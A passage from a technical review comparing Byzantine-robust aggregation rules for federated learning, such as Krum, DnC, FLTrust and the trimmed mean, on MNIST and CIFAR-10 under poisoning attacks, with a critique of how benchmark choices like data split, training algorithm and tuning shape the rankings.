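ClippedClustering has the highest average under attack in all four columns. It also came first in three of the four MNIST settings, and Krum narrowly beat it in the fourth (FedSGD with non-IID data), by 76.3% to 74.9%. But Li and colleagues designed ClippedClustering themselves, and a rule's designers usually know best how to set it up. There is some evidence against such an advantage, because AutoGM, which they had proposed earlier, did no better overall than Krum.

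ClippedClustering ranks first, and the order of the other rules depends on the setting. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean rank next with FedAvg and IID data, but with FedSGD they fall slightly below the plain mean. With FedSGD and non-IID data, the plain mean ranks second.

The averages also don't show that some rules either work or fail completely, depending on the attack. Cosine clustering averaged 43.6% accuracy with FedAvg and IID data because its accuracy stayed above 75% under three attacks and was exactly 10% under the other three.

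### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Krum lowers accuracy even when every client is honest. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it reached 67.5%, compared with 82.4% for the mean. One likely reason is that the server uses only one client's batch of 64 images in each round and discards the other 19.

On non-IID data, Krum's accuracy fell to 10%, which is random guessing, while the mean's was 81.2%. The coordinate-wise median also fell to 10%, and the geometric median to 17.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that Krum and the two geometric medians tend to pick a single update, which represents the group badly when each client has no examples of some classes. They advise caution with all four rules on highly non-IID data.

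The trimmed mean seems to avoid this loss, with a clean accuracy of 81.0%, probably because the server trimmed nothing when there were no attackers. Its clean accuracies on MNIST match the plain mean's to the second decimal in all four settings. Trimming nothing requires knowing that there are no attackers. An operator who trimmed five values from each end as a precaution might do much worse, since with 20 clients that leaves only the middle ten values, and taking the median of the same values led to random guessing.

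With five Byzantine clients, FedSGD and non-IID data, the trimmed mean ended at exactly 10% accuracy under all six attacks. Two of these attacks hardly hurt the plain mean, which kept 79.4% under weak IPM and 68.0% under label flipping. Much of the trimmed mean's loss may therefore have come from the trimming itself.

### Why ALIE's effect varies so much

On IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, the ALIE attack reduced the accuracy of six of the nine rules to 10%, including the plain mean and ClippedClustering. With FedAvg on the same data, all nine rules stayed between 75.4% and 78.5%. On IID MNIST, the attack had almost no effect with either algorithm.

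Li and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the honest updates. ALIE shifts its malicious updates by a multiple of that spread, so the shift shrinks when the honest updates are similar. They infer that taking 50 local steps under FedAvg reduces the variation between clients, and note that gradients usually vary less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

An experiment with FedSGD and IID CIFAR-10 tested whether larger batches make aggregation rules more robust. The batch size rose from 64 images to 128, 512 and finally 2,500, which is all the data a client has. The plain mean, the trimmed mean, centered clipping, AutoGM and ClippedClustering all became more robust, but only ClippedClustering reached an acceptable accuracy. Such large batches also require a lot of computation from clients in every round.

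It is hard to explain in this way why plain cosine clustering reached 77.5% under ALIE with the default batch size, while ClippedClustering got 10%. Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, so the two rules should sort the same set of updates into the same groups. Perhaps the gap came from chance differences between the two training runs.

### When an attack raises accuracy

In some test settings, accuracy was higher with attackers than without. With FedSGD on non-IID MNIST, Krum reached 78.6% without an attack and 93.8% under ALIE. With FedAvg, the geometric median rose from 46.6% to 96.4%.

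Li and colleagues do not explain this, but it is probably because Krum tends to select the ALIE attackers' vector, which is the honest mean with a small shift. The shift does little harm on MNIST, so the server gets almost the mean of 15 honest clients' updates, which is far better than one client's update when the clients' data differ.

The geometric median should behave in the same way. If k updates coincide at a point, that point is the geometric median as long as the unit vectors from it towards all the other updates add up to a vector no longer than k. With 15 honest updates about equally far from their mean, and z = 0.25 as the ALIE formula gives here, that length is

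15 · 0.25 / √(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 3.6

The five Byzantine updates are identical, and 3.6 is less than 5, so the geometric median is exactly the attackers' vector. The published accuracies fit this explanation. Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM all reached 96.44% on non-IID MNIST and 97.86% on IID MNIST when tested with FedAvg under the ALIE attack, as they would if all three rules produced the same vector in every round.

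With FedAvg on non-IID MNIST, Krum reached the same accuracy, 74.81%, under noise, sign flipping and strong IPM. It probably rejected every Byzantine update in these runs, since the server would then have trained on the same honest updates each time. Even so, its accuracy is about 22 points below what the plain mean achieves with no attackers.

Another odd result looks more like an accident. With FedSGD on non-IID CIFAR-10, centered clipping reached 53.4% accuracy without an attack but 80.2% under weak IPM. Weak IPM gives the server no new useful information, so the clean run may have gone badly. Li and colleagues' table gives one accuracy per setting and no range over repeated runs, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better.

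### More attackers, and an attack on the winner

Li and colleagues also varied the number of Byzantine clients, using FedAvg and IID CIFAR-10. A single client out of 20 sending weak IPM updates lowered the accuracy of Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM by about 10 points. A single client using noise, sign flipping or strong IPM also seriously damaged centered clipping and cosine clustering.

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering performed better, especially with few attackers. ClippedClustering was weak against label flipping, which hurt it more as the number of attackers grew. With five attackers, it reached 63.1%, below the plain mean's 69.5%.

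The attack that Li and colleagues designed against ClippedClustering weakened it further. With FedSGD and IID data, the rule tolerated up to 15% Byzantine clients with little loss, but training became unstable above 25%. On non-IID data, 15% was enough to make the models diverge. FedAvg helped on IID data, and on MNIST the model converged at every fraction of Byzantine clients they tried.

In one of the diverging runs, on non-IID MNIST, the model's error measure rose to 100,000, the upper limit set for the plots, while accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, so it can stay high even when the rest of the output is seriously damaged.

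The study tested only ClippedClustering against an attack designed for it, so these results are not a reason to prefer its competitors.

### Seventeen defences in 2,040 settings

Zhang and colleagues used their benchmark, FLPoison, for a much larger comparison. They combined 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits, giving 2,040 settings. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training algorithms were FedSGD and FedOpt, and the non-IID split was the milder Dirichlet one (α = 0.5). Eight of the attacks were untargeted. The other seven, mostly backdoors, were meant to make the model give wrong answers chosen by the attacker.

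Several of the defences are new here:

- **FLTrust** needs a small clean dataset on the server. The server computes its own update from these data, gives each client a weight according to how closely its update points in the same direction, and ignores clients that point the opposite way. It also rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
- **DnC** looks for the direction in which the updates differ most. The server takes a random subset of the coordinates, subtracts the mean, finds that direction with a singular value decomposition, and discards the updates that lie furthest along it. Colluding attackers tend to stand out there because they all push the same way.
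- **FLAME** groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones to the median length, and adds random noise to the result.
- **Norm clipping** shortens every update above a fixed length and then takes the mean.

The next table shows the main results, each averaged over both algorithms and both data splits. The first two columns give accuracy in percent under the eight untargeted attacks. The last two show how often the targeted attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

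| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Centered clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
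| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |

FLTrust and DnC perform best against untargeted attacks on both datasets. FLTrust has an advantage over the other rules in the table because only its server holds clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC needs no such data, but its server must use f to calculate how many updates to discard.

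On MNIST, six robust rules did worse than the plain mean. Three of them, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, were probably tested outside the conditions under which they are supposed to work. The MNIST runs seem to have had 24 Byzantine clients out of 50. The original Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of Byzantine clients and n is the total, and this just fails. Bulyan would need at least 99 clients. The CIFAR-10 runs seem to have had only 4 Byzantine clients out of 20, which meets both conditions, and there all three rules beat the mean.

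ALIE's results support this reading. ALIE did great damage on MNIST, where 24 of 50 clients were malicious and its formula gives z = 1.43, but almost none on CIFAR-10, where 4 of 20 were malicious and the formula gives z = 0.16. Zhang and colleagues also attribute its weakness on CIFAR-10 to the small z.

Bucketing came last on both datasets. If each group had two updates, 4 Byzantine clients out of 20 could corrupt 4 of the 10 group averages, which again narrowly violates the original Krum's condition.

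### Which attacks did the most damage?

Averaged over the defences, the untargeted attacks left these accuracies, in percent:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| IPM | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| ALIE | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Fang attack | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 |

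Gaussian noise and the Fang attack were the most harmful attacks on CIFAR-10, while IPM, Min-Sum and ALIE led on MNIST by small margins. The number of attackers may explain this difference more than the datasets do. IPM reverses the plain mean at an ε of about 1.1 when 24 of 50 clients are attackers, but at an ε of 4 when 4 of 20 are, so the same ε can do severe damage in one test and little in the other.

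Random noise did well even against defences that should easily detect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because honest updates look more like Gaussian noise as training converges. They also note that noise and sign flipping can make large changes that some defences are not built to withstand. Averaging over many defences makes this kind of attack look stronger, because a few complete failures lower the average a lot.

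The Min-Sum attack did far more damage when the data were uneven. On MNIST with FedSGD, average accuracy under the attack was 87.9% on IID data and 26.0% on non-IID data. Some gap was expected, because uneven data loosen the attack's distance limit.

### FedSGD, FedOpt and the number of attackers

Most defences did better against untargeted attacks with FedOpt than with FedSGD. On non-IID CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 71.5% and DnC's from 52.3% to 75.4%, while FLTrust's rose only from 69.3% to 70.8%. Zhang and colleagues think that several local steps between rounds smooth out small deviations and make large ones easier to detect. But some of the gain is unrelated to attacks, because average accuracy without an attack also rose by roughly ten points.

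They also varied the number of Byzantine clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50, using noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack. Krum lost about 35% and FLAME about 20%, while DnC and FLTrust lost only about 1%.

DnC performed impressively with almost half the clients Byzantine, but that result covers only three attacks. Over all eight untargeted attacks, DnC averaged 66.1% accuracy on non-IID MNIST with FedSGD, compared with 88.3% for FLTrust.

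### Targeted attacks change the ranking

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan look mediocre against untargeted attacks, but they were the three best defences against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. These attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against Multi-Krum, compared with 57.9% against the plain mean and 54.5% against the coordinate-wise median.

This is probably because these rules can reject a client's whole update, including the backdoor. Norm clipping and centered clipping keep part of every update, and the plain mean keeps every update in full. If the attackers repeat their contribution in every round, the small part that remains may be enough to implant the backdoor.

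A more recent test supports this for Krum and Multi-Krum. *LiBRA* (2026) counted the rounds in which each rule admitted at least one of two adversaries, using the last ten rounds of every run. Under two backdoor attacks and two attacks with false labels, Krum and Multi-Krum admitted neither in any of the 90 rounds per attack. Bulyan admitted at least one in 24 of 90 rounds when the backdoor's trigger was a single pixel, and in 5 when it was nine pixels.

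In Zhang and colleagues' tests on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, the targeted attacks succeeded only 9.4% of the time against Krum, but the model's overall accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 55.0% for the plain mean. Krum is therefore not a good general choice. FLAME is the better compromise, with fairly high accuracy under untargeted attacks and low success rates for targeted ones on both datasets.

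### What the rules cost to run

Zhang and colleagues measured running times on MNIST with IID data and FedSGD. Most of the rules based on simple statistics, including Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan, took 15 to 53 times as long as the mean. DnC took 735 times as long.

DeepSight was the slowest rule, taking 1.71 million times as long as averaging. It is a backdoor defence that groups clients by how their models behave and tests the models on up to 20,000 random inputs. If averaging took a tenth of a millisecond, DeepSight would take almost three minutes per round.

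These multiples make the faster rules seem slower than they are, because averaging the updates of a tiny network takes almost no time. How the computation grows with the number of clients matters more. Krum needs the distance between every pair of clients' updates, so the server computes 1,225 distances for 50 clients but 499,500 for 1,000. The computation for the coordinate-wise median grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

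Attackers have costs too. The Fang attack, with its repeated runs of Krum, took 97 times as long as normal training.

### An earlier benchmark with ten clients

Huang, Ye and colleagues compared eight defences on four image datasets in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023). They split the data among ten clients, two or four of them malicious, using Dirichlet distributions with α = 0.5 and 0.3. The attacks were random noise, Min-Sum and two kinds of label flipping, in which malicious clients changed half their labels. The clients trained with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each local model close to the shared one.

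DnC was the steadiest defence here too. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and four malicious clients, it kept between 55.5% and 58.4% under all four attacks, against 67.2% for training without attackers. The geometric median was better under label flipping, at 66.3% and 61.7%, but fell to about 11% under noise and Min-Sum. (The server ran only three steps of the approximation, which may have been too few.)

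Bulyan's conditions allow only one Byzantine client among ten, so they were unlikely to be met. Bulyan still kept about 51% under both the noise and Min-Sum attacks, while Multi-Krum had 13% and 11% in the same setting.

Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. On MNIST with α = 0.5, under one kind of label flipping, Multi-Krum reached 10.0% accuracy with two malicious clients and 91.8% with four. Two more attackers are unlikely to have helped, so something probably went wrong in the run with two.

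FLTrust was the best defence in Zhang and colleagues' study but close to useless in Huang and colleagues' study. On MNIST, its accuracy was about 11% in most of the tests, which a model can get by always answering "1". The server's clean data were photographs of house numbers, while the clients trained on handwritten digits. An update computed from such different images is apparently a poor guide to which clients are honest.

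### Where the studies agree and differ

All three comparisons found that uneven data make the rules less reliable, and newer work with mixed attacks found the same. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) ran six different attacks at once among 25 clients. Every rule lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and again when the number of Byzantine clients rose from 6 to 12.

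The plain mean also performs better than its theoretical weakness suggests. It beat most robust rules in Li and colleagues' hardest setting and several of them in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), with 45% to 50% of clients malicious on MNIST, the mean fell to 81% and the geometric median to 71%. That paper left out Krum and its variants as too unstable. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) found the trimmed mean and the median best against untargeted attacks, with Krum close behind. But on one medical dataset, the mean was more robust than either the trimmed mean or the median once half the clients were under attack.

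The mean is still unsafe. In Li and colleagues' tests, strong IPM and noise attacks always reduced its accuracy to about 10%. It does well on average when many of the attacks are designed to get past robust rules, because those attacks often hurt the mean less.

Studies can report very different results for the same rule, such as the coordinate-wise median. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, its average accuracy under attack was 10.0% in Li and colleagues' study and 61.0% in Zhang and colleagues'. Both studies probably used 20 clients, with five Byzantine in one and four in the other. The most important difference is probably the data split, which was more skewed in Li and colleagues' study (α = 0.1) than in Zhang and colleagues' (α = 0.5), because the median failed in the former even without an attacker. The models and attacks also differed, and Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate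 for some defences that learned slowly on non-IID data.

The averages also depend on which attacks are included. Centered clipping does well in a suite full of small, careful attacks and badly in one with several crude ones. Averages are also a poor guide to how a rule would perform against the worst attack an operator might face, so ranking the rules by worst-case accuracy could give quite a different order.

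Researchers who propose a rule tend to find that it performs best. For example, Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024) report in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* that their own rule, WFAgg, outperforms Multi-Krum and clustering. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues were not introducing a rule of their own, so their agreement on DnC is more convincing.

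For a server with no clean data, the evidence best supports DnC against untargeted attacks, if the operator can accept its running time and make a reasonable guess at f. The coordinate-wise median is a faster option when the data are only moderately uneven. ClippedClustering might be better than either, but of the three studies, only the one by Li and colleagues tested it, and that study did not include DnC.

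## How do the dataset, the data split and the training algorithm change the result?

Li and colleagues' results for the coordinate-wise median were about 50 points from Zhang and colleagues', but the two studies differed in too many choices to tell which ones mattered. Finding out requires changing one choice at a time, which Khan and colleagues tried with the trimmed mean after surveying how 50 papers on defences had set up their tests. They had covered the same papers more briefly in a workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023).

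### What 50 papers chose

Khan and colleagues describe the 50 papers as top-tier work from the past five years. They give no search terms or inclusion criteria, and the list fits that description only loosely, since it includes a 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues and several preprints. They classified each paper by reading its experimental setup and sometimes had to infer a choice, as with one paper that never named its training algorithm but gave pseudocode for FedAvg.

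| Choice | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Dataset | about 30% rely on MNIST |
| Data split | about 50% use IID data |
| Training algorithm | about 40% use FedSGD |
| Setting | 24% test cross-device training |
| Attacks | about 40% use only simple attacks |
| Score | 4% report results for individual clients |

(Cross-device training involves thousands to millions of devices, of which the server picks a few each round.)

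In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Khan and colleagues write that around 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but in the body they write that MNIST makes up 30% of the works. Their tables support neither claim, because 35 of the 50 papers (70%) use MNIST and 7 (14%) use only MNIST. The wording from 2023 fits best: about 30% of the papers base most of their conclusions on MNIST, even if they also tried other datasets. Readers can't check this figure by counting, because it depends on a judgement about each paper.

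The figures for the split, the algorithm and the attacks are more reliable. The tables list 22 papers with IID data (44%) and 21 with FedSGD (42%). About 14 papers tested only simple attacks such as noise, label flipping and sign flipping, and six more added only a backdoor, for a combined 40%. Simple attacks are not always weak, as Li and colleagues' tests of the noise attack showed.

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (2022) offers a partial cross-check, with a much more careful selection. It covers 48 papers on attacks, chosen from 756 candidates found by searching four databases and the contents of selected journals and conferences. Of the 48, 56% used MNIST, and only 23% used data that originally came from separate users, which is close to the 22% that Khan and colleagues found among defence papers. But most of the 48 papers are about stealing private data rather than damaging the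 model, so the two surveys cover rather different fields.

### How much does the dataset matter?

Khan and colleagues trained models on four datasets, using the trimmed mean and making 20% of the clients Byzantine. Besides MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes that records who wrote each one, so each writer can serve as a client. The attackers used Stat-Opt. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues give these accuracies in percent (the last two columns follow from them):

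| Dataset | No attack | Stat-Opt | Points lost | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 96.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| FEMNIST | 82 | 65 | 17 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82 | 50 | 32 | 2.8 |

Both papers also state that accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 1%, which doesn't match these figures. The 2025 paper gives the largest decline as 50%, on CIFAR-10, but 50% appears to be the accuracy after the attack, and the decline was 32 points. In a separate test with AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, Khan and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall by a similar amount, from 70.8% to 42.7%.

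Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust" and attribute the pattern to task difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a model can classify nearly all of them correctly even when it is some way from its best state. An experimenter who sees 96.7% accuracy therefore can't tell whether the aggregation rule stopped the attack or the task was too easy for the attack to matter.

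The attack multiplied the error rate on MNIST by 2.5, more than on FEMNIST and almost as much as on CIFAR-10. So the attack did affect the trimmed mean on MNIST, and the loss in accuracy looks small mainly because there were so few errors to begin with.

An easy task can also make attackers easier to detect, because honest clients tend to send similar updates and a malicious update then stands out. Khan and colleagues saw this with FLDetector, the defence that removes clients whose updates keep differing from its predictions. They made MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST slightly harder by adding noise to the pictures or the labels. FLDetector still caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without removing any honest ones, but it caught none on FEMNIST.

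FedRecover's results also varied by dataset. This method repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that honest clients would have sent. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below that of a model trained without attackers. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points below that baseline.

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the dataset. The CIFAR-10 runs used a larger network, and the FEMNIST runs had 300 clients instead of 100. FEMNIST is also naturally uneven because people's handwriting differs, so some of its difficulty may come from the split.

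### Two ways to make data uneven

Researchers who start from an ordinary dataset such as CIFAR-10 must divide it among simulated clients themselves. Besides the Dirichlet split, Khan and colleagues examined the Fang split, which comes from the paper that introduced the Fang attack. Six of the 50 surveyed papers use the Fang split, and four of those six share authors with the paper that introduced it.

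For a dataset with C classes, the experimenter divides the clients into C groups. A picture of class i goes to group i with probability b, called the bias, and to each other group with probability

(1 − b)/(C − 1)

The clients in each group then divide its pictures at random. (The 2025 paper gives b/(C − 1) for the other groups, which must be a slip, because the probabilities would not add up to one.)

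Suppose the experimenter divides CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures among 100 clients with b = 0.9. The aeroplane group gets about 4,500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes and about 56 pictures of every other class. Each of its ten clients gets about 450 aeroplanes and five or six pictures of each other class. Because these clients have almost the same mix of classes, their updates differ only by chance. The data are therefore IID within each group, although they are non-IID across groups.

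Under the Dirichlet split, the experimenter draws new shares for every class, so no such groups form. With 100 clients and α = 0.1, a client has 50 aeroplane pictures on average, but the standard deviation is about 150 and roughly half of the clients have none. The clients also differ in how much data they have. Their totals range from almost nothing to about 2,000 pictures in a plot by Khan and colleagues, while under the Fang split every client has about 500.

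They recommend the Dirichlet split because real clients also have different amounts of data and often lack some classes. That reason seems right, but neither split reproduces differences within a class, such as two people writing the same letter differently.

### Which split is harder to defend?

On Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, the trimmed mean looks much safer under the Fang split than under the Dirichlet split. At the most uneven Fang setting tested (b = 0.9), the Stat-Opt attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 75%. Under the most uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1), accuracy after the attack was 59%, 16 points lower.

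Khan and colleagues attribute this to how much the clients differ, since a malicious update is harder to detect when the honest updates are spread out. They argue that clients differ more under the Dirichlet split because the Fang split leaves the clients within each group alike.

But the two settings may not be equally uneven. One way to compare them is to calculate the chance that two random pictures from one client belong to the same class. With ten classes, this is b² + (1 − b)²/9 under the Fang split and, on average, about (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) under the Dirichlet split. The next table lists this chance beside the published accuracies. The FedSGD results come from Khan and colleagues' tests of FedRecover and were measured before the repair.

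| Training | Split | Same-class chance | No attack | Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Fang, b = 0.1 | 10% | 89 | 84 |
| FedAvg | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 25% | 88 | 80 |
| FedAvg | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 55% | 86 | 59 |
| FedAvg | Fang, b = 0.9 | 81% | 84 | 75 |
| FedSGD | Fang, b = 0.3 | 14% | 85.2 | 78.7 |
| FedSGD | Dirichlet, α = 0.7 | 21% | 84.7 | 77.3 |
| FedSGD | Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | 33% | 85.0 | 73.7 |
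| FedSGD | Fang, b = 0.7 | 50% | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| FedSGD | Fang, b = 1 | 100% | 84.6 | 35.8 |

(With ten classes, b = 0.1 is simply IID data.)

With FedSGD, accuracy under attack falls steadily as the same-class chance rises, and the type of split makes no visible difference. The Fang split at b = 0.7 lowered accuracy by 24 points. This pattern does not hold with FedAvg, where the Fang split at b = 0.9 is the most skewed of the four but gives far higher accuracy than the Dirichlet split at α = 0.1.

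The size of the clients' datasets is a likelier reason for the trimmed mean's protection than similarity within groups, which should have helped with FedSGD too. In Khan and colleagues' version of FedAvg, each client goes through all its data a fixed number of times per round. A client with 2,000 pictures takes 20 times as many steps as one with 100, and usually sends a much longer update. This spreads out the honest updates, which leaves more room for malicious ones. Under FedSGD, every client sends one gradient from one batch, so the amount of data hardly matters.

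This is a guess based on nine runs with different settings. A test with a Dirichlet split that gives every client the same number of images could confirm or refute it.

### Why does FedAvg suffer less than FedSGD?

On all four datasets, Khan and colleagues found that FedAvg did at least as well under attack as FedSGD, in 5% to 20% as many rounds. They attribute this to FedAvg's faster convergence, which leaves attackers fewer rounds in which to do damage. In the paper that introduced FedRecover, the Stat-Opt attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% when the model was trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds with FedAvg and lost two points of accuracy.

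Tuning probably explains some of this gap. Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg for high accuracy but set up FedSGD to match the accuracy in earlier papers. This made sense because they wanted to show that those papers had used a poor baseline, but it makes the comparison between the two algorithms uneven. The FedRecover experiment on MNIST used a learning rate of 0.0003, while Li and colleagues started FedSGD at 0.1 with a different network and reached 97.1% accuracy without attackers, one point less than with FedAvg.

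FedAvg still had an advantage with the trimmed mean on IID MNIST, where Li and colleagues' six attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points under FedSGD and 0.7 under FedAvg. FedAvg ran for a tenth as many rounds but took 50 local steps in each, so this result fits both the speed explanation and Li and colleagues' own, that local steps reduce the variation between honest updates.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) trained on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 150 clients, using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. They raised the number of local steps per round from 5 to 35 and made each step proportionally smaller, so a client should move the model about as far in a round with 35 steps as with 5. With more steps, the update averages more gradients and contains less noise. Accuracy improved against the stronger attacks, and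 a shorter run can't be the reason because the number of rounds stayed the same.

Their theory also predicts where the benefit should stop. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the error that Byzantine clients can cause even after unlimited training is at most proportional to

κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²)

Here K is the number of local steps, σ² measures the random noise in a client's gradients, and ζ² measures how much the honest clients' true gradients differ because their data differ. More local steps reduce the noise term but not the ζ² term. If all clients have the same distribution, ζ² is zero, and going from 1 step to 50 makes the bound 50 times smaller. If σ² and ζ² are equal, the same increase only reduces the sum from 7 to 6.02 times their common value, or by 14%.

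This formula also shows why uneven data help attackers under any training algorithm. If honest clients disagree because their data differ, the server can't average out that disagreement by asking clients to do more work, so attackers can always exploit it.

Li and colleagues' results roughly fit the prediction. On IID MNIST, switching the trimmed mean from FedSGD to FedAvg cut the average loss by 80%. On MNIST with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, the switch cut the loss by 58%, from 35.0 to 14.8 points. The theory concerns gradient size, not accuracy, so only the direction of the difference between the two reductions means much.

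Allouah and colleagues' guarantee requires the step size to shrink as K grows, because otherwise each client drifts towards a model that suits its own data. Li and colleagues started both algorithms at the same learning rate, and on non-IID CIFAR-10 the plain mean did about 18 points worse with FedAvg even without attackers. FedAvg is therefore not the better choice in that setting just because it loses less to the attack.

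So lower noise explains at least part of FedAvg's advantage, and tuning explains some of the gap in Khan and colleagues' tests. Speed may also matter, because attacks such as ALIE build up over many rounds. But a longer run also gives honest clients more rounds to correct the model, and none of these studies changed only the number of rounds.

Of the common choices, IID data usually make a defence look better than it is, while FedSGD makes it look worse, at least against attacks that exploit noise. Sixteen of the 50 surveyed papers use both, so it isn't obvious whether their results overstate or understate how well the defences work.

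### Does MNIST still have a use?

Li and colleagues' tables allow a comparison in which all three choices vary while the clients, the attack and the rule stay the same. These are their accuracies for the trimmed mean, first without an attack and then under strong IPM (ε = 100), with 5 of 20 clients Byzantine:

| Dataset | Split | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IID | 97.1 / 89.0 | 98.1 / 95.7 |
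| MNIST | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 96.7 / 12.6 | 96.9 / 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 82.1 / 35.0 | 80.8 / 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 81.0 / 10.0 | 63.0 / 18.6 |

Under attack, changing only the split reduced accuracy more than changing only the dataset. With FedSGD, moving from an IID to an uneven split of MNIST cut accuracy from 89.0% to 12.6%, while moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 on IID data cut it from 89.0% to 35.0%. MNIST, an easy test on IID data, can therefore be a hard one when the split is uneven, so calling it intrinsically robust is too strong.

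A good result on MNIST is weak evidence that an aggregation rule is robust in other settings. Anyone who tested ClippedClustering only on MNIST, for example, would have missed its complete failure under ALIE on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD.

A bad result on MNIST is much more informative than a good one. Across all the rules, attacks, splits and algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy on MNIST fell below 20% in 36 cases. In every one of them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 27% in the same setting. MNIST models are small and train quickly, so it makes sense to test a new rule on unevenly split MNIST before trying harder datasets, and to drop it if it fails.

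## How much of a ranking comes from tuning and code?

Two experimenters can agree on the dataset, the split, the algorithm and the attack and still rank the rules differently, because they also have to choose a learning rate, a batch size and several other numbers. Three studies made these choices for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Karimireddy and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
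| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.01 | 0.1, falling to 0.025 | starts at 0.01, lower for some slow defences |
| Server learning rate | no separate rate | 1 | 1 |
| Client momentum | 0, 0.9 and 0.99 | not stated | 0.9 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Length of training | 100 passes through the data | 6,000 rounds (FedSGD) or 600 (FedAvg) | 800 rounds (FedSGD) or 500 (FedOpt) |
| Clipping radius τ | 100, reduced with momentum | not stated | only in the code |
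| Value of f given to the rule | the true one | apparently the true one | apparently the true one |

Apart from Zhang and colleagues' lower learning rate for slow defences, nearly every training setting is the same for all rules within each study.

A shared learning rate suits some rules better than others. The trimmed mean often returns an update that is too short, so the model learns more slowly than with the plain mean. Krum returns one client's noisy update and may need smaller steps. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, a slow rule can score lower than it would in a longer run.

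Batch size and momentum both change how noisy the honest updates are, and therefore how much room an attacker has. With momentum β, a client sends

m ← (1 − β)g + βm

where g is its new gradient. As long as the model changes slowly, this cuts the variance of the noise to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its former value. For β = 0.9 that is 1/19, about the same effect as a batch 19 times as large, without the extra computation. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum generally helped every rule, especially against ALIE and IPM.

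Raising the server's learning rate can strengthen a backdoor attack by one measure and weaken it by another. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied this rate in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, on a model trained with the plain mean. At a high rate, the backdoor took hold faster but disappeared faster once the attack stopped. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 but fixed it at 0.1 when comparing defences.

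### How the radius limits an attack

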